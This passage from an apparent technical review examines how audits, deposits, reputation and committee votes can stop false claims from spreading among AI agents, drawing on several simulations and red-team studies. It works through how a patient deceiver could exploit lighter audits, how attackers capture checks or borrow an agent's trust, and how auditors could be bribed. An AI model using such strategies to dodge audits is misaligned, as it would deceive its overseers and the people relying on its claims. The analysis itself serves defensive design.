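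These figures follow from values that Mittal chose, and the simulation involved no language models. The formula also assumes that every caught error is corrected at no further cost and that agents fail independently. Mittal gives a cautious bound that doesn't require independence. The chance that a chain fails is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step. For the reliable chain with checks, that sum is 5 × 4% = 20%, so at least 80% of results are correct.

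### Free-riding on other agents' checks

A signed record benefits every agent that receives the claim, but only one agent does the work of checking. Each would therefore prefer that another do it, which is called a *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose checking lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and every agent's expected payoff falls by 5 if nobody checks. In the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, each skips the check just often enough that the others are indifferent between checking and skipping. Adding agents that could check then makes it more likely that none of them does. With two agents, nobody checks 4% of the time. With 100, each checks only 1.6% of the time, and nobody checks in about 20% of cases.

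*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) studies free-riding in a simulated population whose members gradually copy successful strategies. Groups of eight can avert a shared loss if enough members contribute a tenth of their wealth, but nobody knows how many contributions are needed. A member can pay 1% of its wealth to reveal the number to the whole group.

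Whether buyers of information earn more than free-riders depends on how likely the loss is when a group fails. When that risk is low, free-riders earn more than the buyers who inform them. When the risk is high enough for cooperation to become common, buyers earn more, because a free-rider in a group without a buyer has no information and doesn't contribute. Buyers and free-riders coexist in both cases.

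The researchers then let players pass information along a network. More groups succeeded, but far fewer players bought information under two of the four assumptions about how many contributions were needed. Each buyer sent out true information that competed with false information, so false reports travelled farther where buyers were scarce. False information did up to three times as much damage when it started at hubs as when it started at random positions, though the population recovered after the researchers removed the source.

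Players in this model act on the first message they receive and can't tell whether it came from a buyer, which makes free-riding more dangerous than it would be with signed records. The model is still a useful warning that as sharing becomes more efficient, fewer agents may verify anything, and the network may look healthy until someone introduces a false claim.

More connections don't necessarily prompt agents to check more, either. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020) models people who hear a true message and a rumour and decide how much effort to spend on verifying them. In equilibrium, that effort doesn't depend on how many people each person meets or how readily messages spread. If verification costs more than a certain amount, nobody verifies, and the rumour becomes as common as the truth. An operator who adds links to a network therefore can't rely on agents to offset the increase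 in *R*.

### Why checking stops

Even agents that want to be right eventually stop checking a claim if each check has a cost. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2026) prove this in *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* for an endless line of agents that each make one decision about the same question. In a network of AI agents, that decision would be whether to relay a claim. Each agent sees what earlier agents did, receives a private hint that is right more often than not, and can then check the claim before deciding. A check can refute a false claim but can't prove a true one, and every later agent sees whether an agent checked and what it found.

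Let *x* be the agent's estimate of the chance that the claim is false, *p* the chance that a check refutes a false claim, *c* the cost of a check and *V* a reward for refuting the claim. Both *c* and *V* are measured relative to the value of a correct decision. The gain from a check is

gain = *pVx* + *D*(*x*) − *c*

The first term is the expected reward. The other motive for checking is *D*(*x*), the improvement in the agent's own decision. For *x* up to 1/2, the agent would relay the claim unless a check refuted it, and *D*(*x*) equals *px*. It then falls to zero at *x* = 1/(2 − *p*), because an agent that is confident the claim is false will reject it whatever the check finds.

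The two motives can leave a gap in which neither leads agents to check. With *p* = 0.5, *V* = 2 and *c* = 0.7, agents check when *x* is between 0.47 and 0.6, or above 0.7. Agents that have already decided to reject a claim may thus check it for the reward, while agents with somewhat weaker doubts do not check.

The proof that checking eventually stops treats false and true claims separately. If the claim is false, each check refutes it with probability *p*, so there are at most 1/*p* checks on average. If the claim is true, every check fails to refute it, and repeated failures push suspicion toward zero until it is too low for another check to be worthwhile to anyone.

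A false claim keeps spreading if agents' suspicion falls too low for them to check it before anyone has caught it. Suppose 10% of claims are false, a check catches 90% of them, private hints are right 70% of the time, and a correct decision is worth 15 checks. Without a reward, an agent checks only if its suspicion exceeds 1/(15 × 0.9), or 7.4%. A warning hint raises the first agent's suspicion to 21%, so the agent checks. A reassuring hint lowers its suspicion to 4.5%, so the agent relays the claim unchecked.

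A false claim can escape in two ways. The first agent may get a warning but miss the fault when it checks, which has probability 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. Public suspicion then drops to 2.5%, and even another warning would raise it to only 5.7%, so nobody checks again. The first agent may instead get a misleading reassurance, which has probability 0.3. The second agent then checks only if it gets a warning, and the claim escapes if that check misses the fault or if the second agent is also reassured. This adds 0.3 × (0.07 + 0.3), or 11%.

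About 18% of false claims get past the first two agents, and every later agent relays them unchecked, although most receive a warning hint. If the first two agents both checked regardless of their hints, only 1% would get past them.

A reward for refutation helps but doesn't remove the problem. If refuting the claim also earns the equivalent of 15 checks, the first agent checks regardless of its hint, and the share of false claims that escape falls to 10%. Once one check finds nothing, however, suspicion is again too low for anyone to keep checking. Signed records can have the same effect, because a record that a check found nothing is valid evidence but discourages the next check.

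In the model, a check that finds nothing wrong doesn't always reduce suspicion. If agents check a claim only when a hint warns them it may be false, checking reveals that they received the hint. When hints are right 70% of the time and a check catches less than 57% of false claims, the revealed hint raises suspicion more than the clean result lowers it. An operator who publishes attempted checks therefore reveals some of the agents' private doubts, which may be useful when checks are weak.

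The result depends on checks that conclusively refute a claim and on a checking cost that never falls close to zero. Cheredina and Lukyanov show that checking can continue forever if some agents can check for free and refutation earns a reward. Random audits of whether claims are true can also sustain checking, because an auditor committed to a fixed rate keeps inspecting a claim after everyone has stopped doubting it.

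### Reputation as a substitute for audits

Reputation can replace some audits because it makes an agent lose more each time an audit catches it. The *AME* simulation mentioned earlier gives the clearest estimate of how many audits it can replace. Its 100 agents sell computing work and can save money by cheating. Over 500 rounds, each agent learns from its own earnings whether honesty or cheating pays better.

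| Controls | Share of honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Deposits and 10% audits | 89.1% |
| Deposits, 10% audits and reputation | 95.7% |
| Deposits and full auditing | 98.8% |

The agents also experimented by choosing at random, and by the paper's formula they still did so about 2.4% of the time at the end. Half of those random choices would be to cheat, so the highest possible honesty rate is about 98.8%. Full auditing therefore removed practically all deliberate cheating, but it cost ten times as much as auditing 10% of tasks.

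Reputation prevented between 6 and 7 dishonest results per 100 tasks without any extra audits. Replacing it with full auditing would prevent another 3 but require 90 more audits, or about 29 for each additional dishonest result prevented. That is worthwhile only when a single dishonest result does more harm than 29 audits cost. Heavy controls can also reduce the useful work a network does, as shown by the welfare losses in Aiersilan and Savitt's SWARM simulation.

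Reputation also reduces the deposit an agent needs. In *AME*, cheating saves an average of 48% of a task's payment, and an agent that auditors catch loses both the payment and its deposit. At a 10% audit probability, the deposit must exceed 0.48/0.1 − 1, or 3.8 payments. If a caught agent would also lose future work worth one payment, the minimum falls to 2.8. *AME* recommends a deposit of 7 payments to allow for variation between agents. It estimates that honesty is then more profitable than cheating in over 99.9% of cases, but a later calculation that assumes a lower effective audit rate gives about 96%.

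### Auditing reputable agents less

An operator could go further and audit agents with good records less often. If 80 of the 100 agents qualify for a 2% audit probability and the rest stay at 10%, the number of audits per 100 relayed claims falls from 10 to 3.6. *AME* doesn't test this, because its simulation audits every agent at the same rate.

The saving is safe only if a good reputation is valuable enough to its owner. At a 2% audit probability, an agent must lose at least 59 from a finding against it. If the penalty is 12, the lost reputation must be worth the other 47, which is what an agent in the worked example earns from 94 claims after paying for its checks. Like suspension, the loss of reputation won't deter an agent that plans to leave soon.

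A patient deceiver can exploit the lower audit rate by working honestly until it qualifies and then lying. At a 2% audit probability, it would send about 56 false claims on average before an audit flagged one, instead of about 11 at 10%. If each lie earns it 5, its expected gain is about 278 instead of 56. It gives up little during the honest period, because it also earns rewards for honest work.

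This agent's reputation won't fall until an audit catches it, as *AME*'s deposit formula assumes of a cheat, so recipients get no warning before then. They may also check its claims less, since the agents in *Trust Between AI Agents* checked partners with reliable records far less. The claims that auditors inspect least would then also be the ones that recipients check least and believe most.

A safer policy is to base the audit probability on how much harm a false claim could do, and to lower it only slightly for agents with good reputations. An operator can audit trusted agents' minor claims less often while auditing their high-stakes claims at the full rate. The lowest rate for any agent should still satisfy the deterrence condition, given the loss that agent would actually suffer.

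### Making each audit cheaper

Lighter audits save effort without giving trusted agents a chance to spread false claims. *SolidWall*, an anonymous draft, describes a system in which a randomly chosen committee votes on each agent's output before other agents can use it. In the main tests, each committee had four auditors and needed three votes to approve an output.

Each auditor reads the output and estimates the probability that it is valid, which takes a single pass through the model. Writing a new answer for comparison would take one pass for every word or part of a word. Four of these estimates take less computation than one ordinary check if each takes less than a quarter as much.

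The researchers tested eight agents, one of them malicious, on questions about common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. On the common-sense questions, misinformation reduced the accuracy of a chain of agents from 91% to 66%, and the committees restored it to 88%. Across all the tests that varied the network, the questions and the attack, the committees recovered between 45% and 88% of the lost accuracy. The paper's claim of over 80% recovery therefore holds only if "recovery" means the system's accuracy under attack as a share of its normal accuracy.

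The paper also reports that *SolidWall* cut delay by about 48% compared with BlockAgent, an earlier system in which all agents take part in checking. This counts only the time that auditing adds, which was 35% for *SolidWall* and 68% for BlockAgent. The paper's individual timings imply smaller overheads of about 24% and 56%, which would make *SolidWall*'s total time about 20% lower than BlockAgent's. On the common-sense questions, *SolidWall* was about 1 percentage point less accurate, so the choice depends on whether that point is worth BlockAgent's extra time.

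Small committees need fewer verdicts but are easier to capture. If 15 of 50 agents are malicious and vote together, they hold at least three seats in about 7.5% of random four-member committees. A committee of seven that needs five votes reduces this to about 2%, but requires nearly twice as many verdicts. Larger committees help less when honest auditors make the same mistakes. In one test, a single auditor often gave false answers written in a confident, authoritative style a validity estimate above 0.6. If all the auditors run the same model, the same answer is likely to fool most of them, so an operator should use any savings to add auditors built on different models before adding more copies of one.

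## Guarding audits and reputations against manipulation

The estimate that malicious agents would capture 7.5% of small committees assumed a fixed number of malicious agents. If agents are easy to register, one party can add as many as it likes. It can also replace any agent that auditors catch, which makes every penalty and bad record temporary.

### Starting again under a new name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) makes the classic argument about this problem, which is summarised in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026). If a community treats newcomers as well as established members, a cheat loses nothing by discarding a bad record and rejoining under a new name. Newcomers therefore have to start at a disadvantage at least as large as the gain from cheating. Honest newcomers bear that disadvantage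 too, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick avoid this by making names free but irreplaceable. A registrar gives each member one name, using cryptography so that even the registrar doesn't know who holds which name.

Because anyone can copy software, the registrar would have to tie each AI agent to a verified owner. Verification costs money and shuts out owners who want to stay anonymous, and a company could still register through subsidiaries. An operator that can't verify owners has to make it expensive to start again under a new identity.

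In the worked example, each claim has a 10% chance of being audited. An agent that skips every check saves 1 per claim and relays about 11 claims before an audit flags it, for a total saving of about 11. If it can return under a new name for less than that, it can repeat this indefinitely. Allowing for false alarms, a restart has to cost at least 11.8, the same as the smallest penalty that deters skipping checks. The table shows how much an honest newcomer loses under different ways of imposing that cost, assuming that an established agent handles 10 claims per period and that locked-up money costs 1% per period.

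| How the operator makes a restart costly | What an honest newcomer pays |
|---|---|
| Non-refundable entry fee of 11.8 | 11.8, or its earnings from 24 claims |
| Half the usual work for five periods | 12.5 in lost earnings |
| Refundable deposit of 11.8 | 0.12 per period |

The deposit costs honest agents by far the least, even counting the 0.06 per relayed claim that they lose to false alarms. The operator should refund it only after auditors have finished with the agent's last claims, because otherwise a cheating agent could withdraw its money before they finish.

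A newcomer with no money can build up the deposit from its first eight payments, but it has only 1.5 at stake on its first claim, so deterring a false one would take an audit probability of 78%. The required probability falls to 20% by the fourth claim and just under 10% by the eighth. Auditing newcomers on this schedule takes about 2.1 audits over their first eight claims, compared with 0.8 at the usual rate.

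### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

A deposit of 11.8 is enough for an agent that gains only what it saves by skipping checks. An agent that clients trust with money could take far more at once. *Tempting the Agent* models an agent that handles more business as its score improves and its record gets longer. Each period, the agent can either earn a share *m* of that business in fees or steal a share *θ* and start again with a damaged reputation.

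If reputations change slowly, honest work is worth *m*/(1 − *β*) per unit of business, where *β* is the value today of one unit received next period. When *θ* is larger than this, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, because the amount the agent can steal grows faster than the future income it would lose. In one of the paper's examples, *θ* is 0.7, *m* is 0.06 and *β* is 0.9, so honest work is worth 0.6 and theft is worth 0.7. A restart costs 5% of the maximum volume of business an agent can have. By the paper's formula, cheating then pays for agents with more than about 45% of that volume, while smaller agents do better to stay honest. If *β* were 0.95, honest work would be worth 1.2, and a better reputation would make cheating less tempting.

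In the same example, a deposit of about 8% of the business an agent handles removes the gain from stealing and starting again. Deterring an agent that steals and leaves for good takes about 14%, because it never pays the restart cost. If locking up money costs 3% per period, a 14% deposit uses up about 7% of an honest agent's fees. Newcomers post little because the deposit grows with their business. These figures assume that a thief always loses its deposit and reputation, so the deposit would have to be larger for false claims that only random audits can catch.

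Deterrence also depends on how much of its record a cheating agent keeps. In the paper's simulations, agents generally gained from cheating in fewer situations when they had to start over afterward than when they kept their name and long record with a lower score. An operator should therefore erase an agent's whole record after a proven lie. Because this would also destroy the reputation of a careful agent flagged by mistake, a second audit should confirm the finding first.

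Larger deposits can also make honest agents less diligent. In the model, agents put effort into quality because better quality brings them more business later, but a deposit that grows with business makes that extra business less profitable. The paper therefore recommends the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

### One party behind many agents

In a *Sybil attack*, a single party poses as many. Refundable deposits are a weak defence because the party gets its money back for every agent that nobody catches. Suppose a party adds 100 agents to the worked example's network and posts a deposit of 12 for each. Locking up this 1,200 costs it about 12 per period, and it now controls half of the agents. If the operator draws two agents at random to check a claim, both belong to that party about 25% of the time. The operator can prevent this by paying to verify who owns each agent and drawing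 the two from different owners.

Prost's review of earlier research suggests that no scoring formula can replace such verification. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system cannot prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. Cheng and Friedman proved that a party can use fake identities to manipulate any symmetric reputation rule, meaning one that scores agents purely by the pattern of ratings among them. The party can copy the whole pattern with fake agents, and the rule must then score the copy of the best-rated agent as highly as the original. Some rules that measure trust outward from a chosen set of agents avoid this, but they disadvantage honest agents with no link to that set.

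Open registries have this problem on a large scale. ERC-8004, a standard for keeping agents' records on blockchains, has separate registries for identities, feedback and verifications of agents' work. It launched on the main Ethereum network in January 2026. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 registered identities on 16 blockchains. The standard doesn't require a verified owner, so that figure is a poor guide to how many parties are behind the agents.

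Feedback can be manipulated too. Under the beta rule, an agent with five good ratings and five bad ones scores 0.5, and forty fake good ratings raise its score to 0.88. Counting one rating per address limits the score to 0.54 if all the fakes come from one address, but changes nothing if they come from forty. Accepting ratings only from paying clients offers limited protection, because a party can pay itself. If the platform keeps 5% of each payment of 1.5, forty fake ratings cost only 3. A larger cut would make fakes more expensive but would also raise the fee on every honest transaction. Random audits are a better basis for reputation, because an agent can't choose which of its claims the auditor inspects.

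An operator that also needs ratings can combine several signals and score each agent by its lowest one. Suppose a liar has 0.3 for audit results, 0.5 for client ratings and 0.4 for the number of independent clients. Inflating its client ratings to 1 would raise its average from 0.40 to 0.57, but its lowest signal would stay at 0.3. In Prost's simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities and groups of colluding accounts lost rank under this method once they manipulated the signals beyond a small amount. However, honest accounts' ranks also matched their quality less closely. For example, a careful specialist with a single client would score badly. Prost also proves that the method can fail if some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the tricks cost.

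Someone who controls many agents can also exploit the other levers:

- **Decay.** The party can rest an agent with a bad score and work through another in the meantime. Resting doesn't help if bad scores recover only through audited claims, but honest agents with low scores then need someone to give them work.
- **Audit probability.** If audit capacity is fixed, the party can flood the network with harmless claims, which lowers the audit probability just as a surge in ordinary traffic would. Charging each claim for its share of the auditing prevents this. If an audit takes as much effort as two checks, the charge is 0.2 per claim, nearly half of what a careful agent keeps.
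- **Penalties.** The party can file false reports against competitors from new names. Under Ye and Steinhardt's rules, a newcomer's first report is enough to trigger an investigation, so each new name brings another chance to make trouble. Requiring a deposit for each report discourages this, but it also discourages honest reports from agents with little money.

### Borrowed trust and captured checks

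An attacker that can use another agent's good reputation doesn't need its own. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded. Agents voted on each other's posts, and the votes determined their reputations.

In one test, the attacker got a trusted agent to make a false claim about another agent. Other agents added invented evidence, and their votes made the claim more visible. One agent correctly objected but received more downvotes than upvotes, so the reputation system penalised it. In another test, the attacker took over the process for checking claims. Agents that looked for confirmation got it from other identities the attacker controlled, and many then did what the attacker wanted.

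These case studies covered one platform, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how often. A small fraction of agents adopted protective habits that limited how far the attacks spread.

Borrowed trust does the most damage when it replaces checking. In the worked example, if a trusted sender raised the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.8, *R* would rise to 2.4 when nobody checks, but only to 0.24 when every agent does. The receiving agent has to choose the evidence itself, for instance by looking up order 81 in the shop's database instead of asking someone the sender recommends. This requires a full check of every claim, including claims from trusted agents. Agents should keep claims that have no independent source labelled as unverified, however many other agents repeat them.

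### Who audits the auditors?

Auditors can lie, take bribes or approve claims without reading them, so they need incentives too. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGIL, a registry for skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that agents can load. At least five auditors, each with a deposit, vote on every skill. SIGIL admits the skill if auditors with at least 60% of the voting weight call it safe. An auditor's weight is its reputation, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and starts at 100.

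An auditor that votes with the majority earns a base payment multiplied by its reputation as a fraction of the maximum reputation. An auditor that votes against the majority loses twice the base payment. Its reputation later rises by 15 if a skill it approved causes no trouble and falls by 30 if the skill proves malicious. Reputation also decays by 0.5% per period, with a half-life of about 138 periods.

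A simulation ran for 600 rounds with 20 auditors, five of them malicious, and drew five auditors for each round. Every auditor started with a balance of 100 and a reputation of 100.

| Type of auditor | Final balance | Final reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Always votes correctly | 189 | 745 |
| Votes correctly 80% of the time | 148 | 327 |
| Votes wrongly in half of its rounds | 35 | 12 |
| Votes correctly 30% of the time | 0 | 6 |

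The result for the 80% auditor is too favourable, because the simulation paid everyone as if they had the maximum reputation. Under SIGIL's actual payment rule, this auditor would break even only at a reputation of 500, so it would probably have lost money. A new auditor must agree with the majority more than 95% of the time to avoid a loss. That makes fake auditors unprofitable, but it also drives out honest newcomers that are right 90% of the time, unless they can afford to lose money until their reputation passes 222.

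*TRUST* gives a numerical example of its reputation-based penalties in which an auditor earns 6 for voting with the majority. An auditor that votes against the majority risks losing 8, with a probability of 20% at the highest reputation and 50% at the lowest. An honest auditor that is wrong 30% of the time therefore earns an average of about 3.7 per vote at the highest reputation and 3.0 at the lowest, so these values don't drive out newcomers.

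An auditor that has the lowest reputation and always votes against the majority loses 4 per vote on average. *TRUST* calculates that its chance of breaking even over a day of 1,440 votes is below 10⁻²⁷. But a dishonest auditor could profit by voting honestly most of the time. Even at the lowest reputation, an auditor that lies in 5% of its votes earns 2.65 per vote on average.

The two systems also differ in how much it costs to bribe an auditor, assuming that the bribed auditor ends up in the minority. In *TRUST*, a lie costs an auditor 7 at the lowest reputation but only 5.3 at the highest, so the most trusted auditors are the cheapest to bribe. In SIGIL, a lie costs a newcomer 2.1 base payments and a top auditor 3, but the top auditor's vote counts ten times as much, so a unit of voting weight costs about a seventh as much to buy from the top auditor. *TRUST* weights votes by deposit,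 which lets a rich party buy influence without bribing anyone. Capping each auditor's voting weight would help in both systems, though it gives up some of the benefit of knowing who has been reliable.

Bribing a majority is much cheaper still. If a developer bribes three of five equally reputable auditors, their votes become the majority, so SIGIL pays the bribed auditors and fines the two honest ones. Only a later re-audit can reverse this. Shen and colleagues call honest voting the unique equilibrium of their game, but their proof assumes that every other auditor votes honestly.

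### When the majority is wrong

Both systems treat a vote as correct when it agrees with the majority. That works if auditors make different mistakes. If five auditors each miss 10% of false claims independently, the majority misses less than 1% of them. If they all miss the same claims, as copies of one model might, the majority misses 10%. *TRUST* hides votes until everyone has committed to one, which prevents auditors from copying each other but doesn't stop them from making the same mistake.

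A majority vote may be unreliable even when auditors' mistakes are independent. *TRUST* assumes that human auditors are wrong 30% of the time and that a tenth of them are malicious. It puts the chance that at least four out of five vote correctly at about 85%, but its own formula gives 39%.

An auditor loses money when it catches an error that the majority shares. A top auditor in SIGIL ends up 3 base payments worse off than if it had voted with the others, and one in *TRUST* loses between 7.6 and 10 on average, depending on its reputation. An auditor would earn more by switching to the model that most of the others use, which would make shared errors more common. Peer prediction has the same weakness when agents rely on the same source.

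Shen and colleagues tested six auditing methods on 1,079 skills, giving each method one vote. Together the methods missed 1.5% of malicious skills, while the best single method missed 5.7%. These results suggest that if auditors all switched to that method to avoid fines, the committee would miss nearly four times as many malicious skills, although it would also raise fewer false alarms.

SIGIL's re-audits are meant to protect dissenters. If a re-audit reverses an approval, every auditor that approved the skill pays a fine of two base payments, and the dissenters share 40% of the total. A top auditor that knows a skill is malicious but expects the other four to approve it loses 2 base payments at once if it votes honestly, and receives 3.2 if a re-audit later reverses the approval. Voting with the others earns it 1 but costs it 2 if the approval is reversed. Leaving aside changes in reputation,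 voting honestly has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of reversal is above 58%. If two auditors dissent and a re-audit proves them right, each recovers only 1.2 of the 2 it lost.

An operator could remove this risk by sending every split vote to a second panel that runs different models, and withholding fines until that panel decides. With the worked example's error rates, about 24% of five-member votes would be split, so the operator would need about a quarter more auditing. This would still miss any error on which all five auditors agree.

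Planting false claims, as in the test for agents that ignore their lookups, can expose such errors. It also catches auditors that approve everything unread. When 10% of claims are false, these auditors would still agree with an accurate majority 90% of the time. Suppose 5% of the claims an auditor sees are planted falsehoods. A real audit catches 90% of them and takes the effort of two checks, so the fine for missing one has to be at least 2/(0.05 × 0.9), or about 44 checks' worth. An honest auditor loses about 0.22 checks' worth per audit to these fines, which its pay has to cover. The operator should also plant true claims, so that auditors can't profit by rejecting everything. At least some of the planted falsehoods should come from errors that a different model or a person found, because an auditor's own model is unlikely to invent errors it can't detect.

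## Testing the settings on simulated and language-model agents

Planted claims test the auditors and, in a test copy of the network, also show whether a given audit probability, penalty and decay factor limit the spread of false claims.

### What to measure

The operator should record how many cascades grow large as well as their average size, because the average can be misleading. In the worked example without any levers, most false claims either die out early or reach around 58 agents, so hardly any cascade is close to the average of 45. The operator should also record the share of received false claims that agents relay, which in the example is 50% without checks and 5% when every agent checks.

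A network can also look safe because agents have stopped passing anything on. Suppose true claims are as likely to be adopted as unchecked false ones. If checks lead agents to reject more than a third of true claims, *R* for true claims falls below 1 and they die out too. The operator should therefore plant true claims as well and record how far they spread. The results should also include the effort spent on audits, most of which goes to checking true claims because most claims are true.

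Results also vary from run to run. Several of the studies below used five runs, for which a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average. With 20 runs, it extends about 0.47 standard deviations. Planting a hundred claims in a single run doesn't replace repeating the run, because all those claims pass through the same agents with the same reputations.

### SWARM: audits and decay among scripted agents

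Aiersilan and Savitt varied the audit probability and the decay factor separately in their SWARM simulation. Five to ten scripted agents interact in pairs over 20 periods of 15 steps. Each interaction receives a score *p*, the estimated probability that it was beneficial. Task progress counts for 40% of the estimate, while rework, rejections by verifiers and the partner's engagement count for 20% each.

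The agent that starts an interaction receives

payoff = *θS* − *τ* − *c* − *ρE* + *wr*

Here *S* is the expected surplus, *ps*⁺ − (1 − *p*)*s*⁻, where *s*⁺ is the gain from a beneficial interaction and *s*⁻ is the loss from a harmful one. The agent keeps a share *θ* of the surplus, transfers *τ* to its partner and pays *c* in taxes and fines. It also bears a share *ρ* of the expected harm to others, *E* = (1 − *p*)*h*, where *h* is the size of the harm. Its reputation *r*, weighted by *w*, adds to its payoff. If *s*⁺ is 2, *s*⁻ is 1 and *p* is 0.75, the surplus is 1.25, and an even split gives each agent 0.625 before the other terms.

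The scripts define seven types of agent:

- Honest agents make good progress with little rework.
- Opportunistic agents put in less effort and ignore harm to others.
- Deceptive agents produce good-looking signals without real progress.
- Adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible.
- Adaptive adversaries do the same, but behave well for a while after a suspension.
- Cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean record, and some copy their partner's behaviour.
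- Threshold dancers keep their scores just good enough to avoid suspension.

The researchers combined these types into seven scenarios and ran each with five random seeds. A *circuit breaker* suspends an agent whose recent interactions look too harmful, and a lower threshold makes it stricter.

| Scenario | Agents | Tax | Circuit-breaker threshold | Audit probability | *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
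| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 0% | none | none | 1.00 |
| Strict governance | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 10% | 0.35 | 25% | 0.85 |
| Adaptive governance | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 5% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.95 |
| Red team | 4 honest, 2 adversarial, 2 adaptive adversaries | 5% | 0.60 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Misalignment | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 2 adversarial, 1 deceptive, 1 cautious | 5% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.95 |
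| Threshold dancers | 2 honest, 3 cautious, 3 threshold dancers | 5% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.95 |
| Collusion | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | none | 0.95 |

The main outcomes are *toxicity*, the average of 1 − *p* over accepted interactions, and *welfare*, the agents' total payoff. In the red-team scenario, interactions stopped after an early phase of exploitation. Threshold dancers produced the highest welfare, 355, and a raised toxicity of 0.353.

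The paper's main finding is that strict governance reduced welfare by 40%, from 181 to 109, while toxicity stayed at 0.300. But the strict scenario also adds an opportunist and an adversary, and each interaction has larger gains, losses and harms, so the comparison doesn't show whether the controls improved safety. They may even have worked, by stopping the added agents from raising toxicity. Running the strict scenario's agents without controls would answer the question, but none of the seven scenarios does this.

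The sweeps make fairer comparisons because they change one setting at a time. They evidently started from the strict settings, since a 25% audit probability gives exactly the same result as the strict scenario.

| Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probability 0% | 0.2985 | 111.9 |
| Audit probability 5% | 0.2986 | 111.6 |
| Audit probability 10% | 0.2995 | 109.3 |
| Audit probability 25% | 0.2996 | 108.5 |
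| Audit probability 50% | 0.2998 | 106.7 |
| *λ* = 0.70 | 0.3032 | 108.2 |
| *λ* = 0.80 | 0.3021 | 107.7 |
| *λ* = 0.90 | 0.2994 | 109.5 |
| *λ* = 0.95 | 0.2951 | 114.2 |
| *λ* = 1.00 | 0.2922 | 117.7 |

Audits made no measurable difference. Toxicity changed by about 0.001 across the whole range, while the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.01. Welfare fell by 5, with a standard deviation of 11 to 12. Slower reputation decay looked somewhat better on both measures, but with only five seeds the size of the benefit is uncertain.

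Most of the lost welfare came from other controls. Removing the tax raised welfare from 109 to 136. Loosening the circuit breaker from 0.35 to 0.80 raised it to 147, but also raised toxicity to 0.327. The circuit breaker therefore improved safety in the strict scenario but considerably reduced welfare. The safety benefit depended on setting the threshold at 0.35, since 0.20 and 0.50 both gave a toxicity of about 0.33.

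### Can scripted agents explain the result?

Audits had no benefit because the agents followed scripts. The clearest evidence is a sweep of *ρ*, the share of harm that agents bear. Toxicity was 0.3150 at all six values from 0 to 1, with the same standard deviation. When *ρ* was 1, each agent lost about 0.10 on the average interaction but kept interacting. Fining an agent that ignores its losses can't deter it and only lowers welfare.

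Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that low audit rates may already deter fully, or that the penalties were too small. They acknowledge that their scripted agents treat the levers as accounting costs, which is enough to explain the flat result. In a separate simulation with *ρ* at 1, they added an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions, and toxicity fell by 34% and welfare recovered strongly. The simulated agents in *AME*, which learn from their own earnings, became far more honest under deposits and audits.

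The decay sweep has a similar limitation. Most of the agents in the strict scenario behave the same way throughout, so old evidence about them stays accurate and forgetting it can only do harm. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret the result as decay demotivating cooperative agents, but these agents follow scripts and have no motivation. Reputation is also part of the payoff formula, so faster decay lowers measured welfare even if no agent changes its behavior. The sweep is therefore weak evidence against decay in a network where owners replace models or agents start behaving badly.

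Toxicity is also a poor measure of deception. By the paper's formula, an honest interaction with a progress score of 0.8, no rework or rejections and unchanged engagement has a *p* of 0.81. A deceptive one with no progress but full engagement has a *p* of 0.77 if verifiers don't reject it. The operator can avoid this problem by planting claims it already knows to be true or false.

In all seven scenarios, each interaction involves one pair of agents, and nothing said in it reaches other agents. SWARM therefore can't show how large a cascade grows, whether an audit intercepts a claim in time, or whether agents relay claims without checking them, but it can show what a group of agents loses under the levers when the agents don't respond to them.

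The SWARM software also supports different network shapes, parameter sweeps and language-model agents. An operator could use it to test containment after adding claims that keep their identity and truth value as agents relay them.

### Votes on shared knowledge

*Deliberative Curation* simulated a group that decides which claims to admit to a shared knowledge base. Its 100 scripted agents followed seven patterns of behaviour and cast reputation-weighted votes without seeing each other's votes. The simulation measured precision, the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance, and compared it with the precision of a simple majority vote.

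Under moderate adversity, the protocol's precision was 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for the majority vote. Under greater stress, it was 80.7%, compared with 74.0%, so about 19 of every 100 accepted contributions were bad instead of 26. Under benign conditions, however, the protocol was slightly less precise than the majority vote. The largest gain, 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points, came from hiding votes until everyone had committed. Reputation weighting added 3.2 points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under stress.

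These results support using reputation to decide whose judgement counts, but provide little evidence about penalties. According to the paper, the simulation never tested the graduated sanctions or the limits on disputes, and didn't validate the discussion meant to precede each vote. The simulation also used only one rate of decay, 1% per round, which gives a half-life of about 69 rounds. And precision alone doesn't measure how many good contributions the group rejected.

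### Do language models respond to reputation?

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a reputation system called RepuNet on 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent assessed its partner and itself in words and with a score from −1 to 1. It then decided whether to gossip about the partner and whether to keep the link between them.

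The agents faced three situations in which an agent can gain by acting selfishly. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the second, agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor handed over money in reliance on a promise that the recipient could break. The table gives the average rate of cooperation, participation or successful investment over the last five rounds of five runs.

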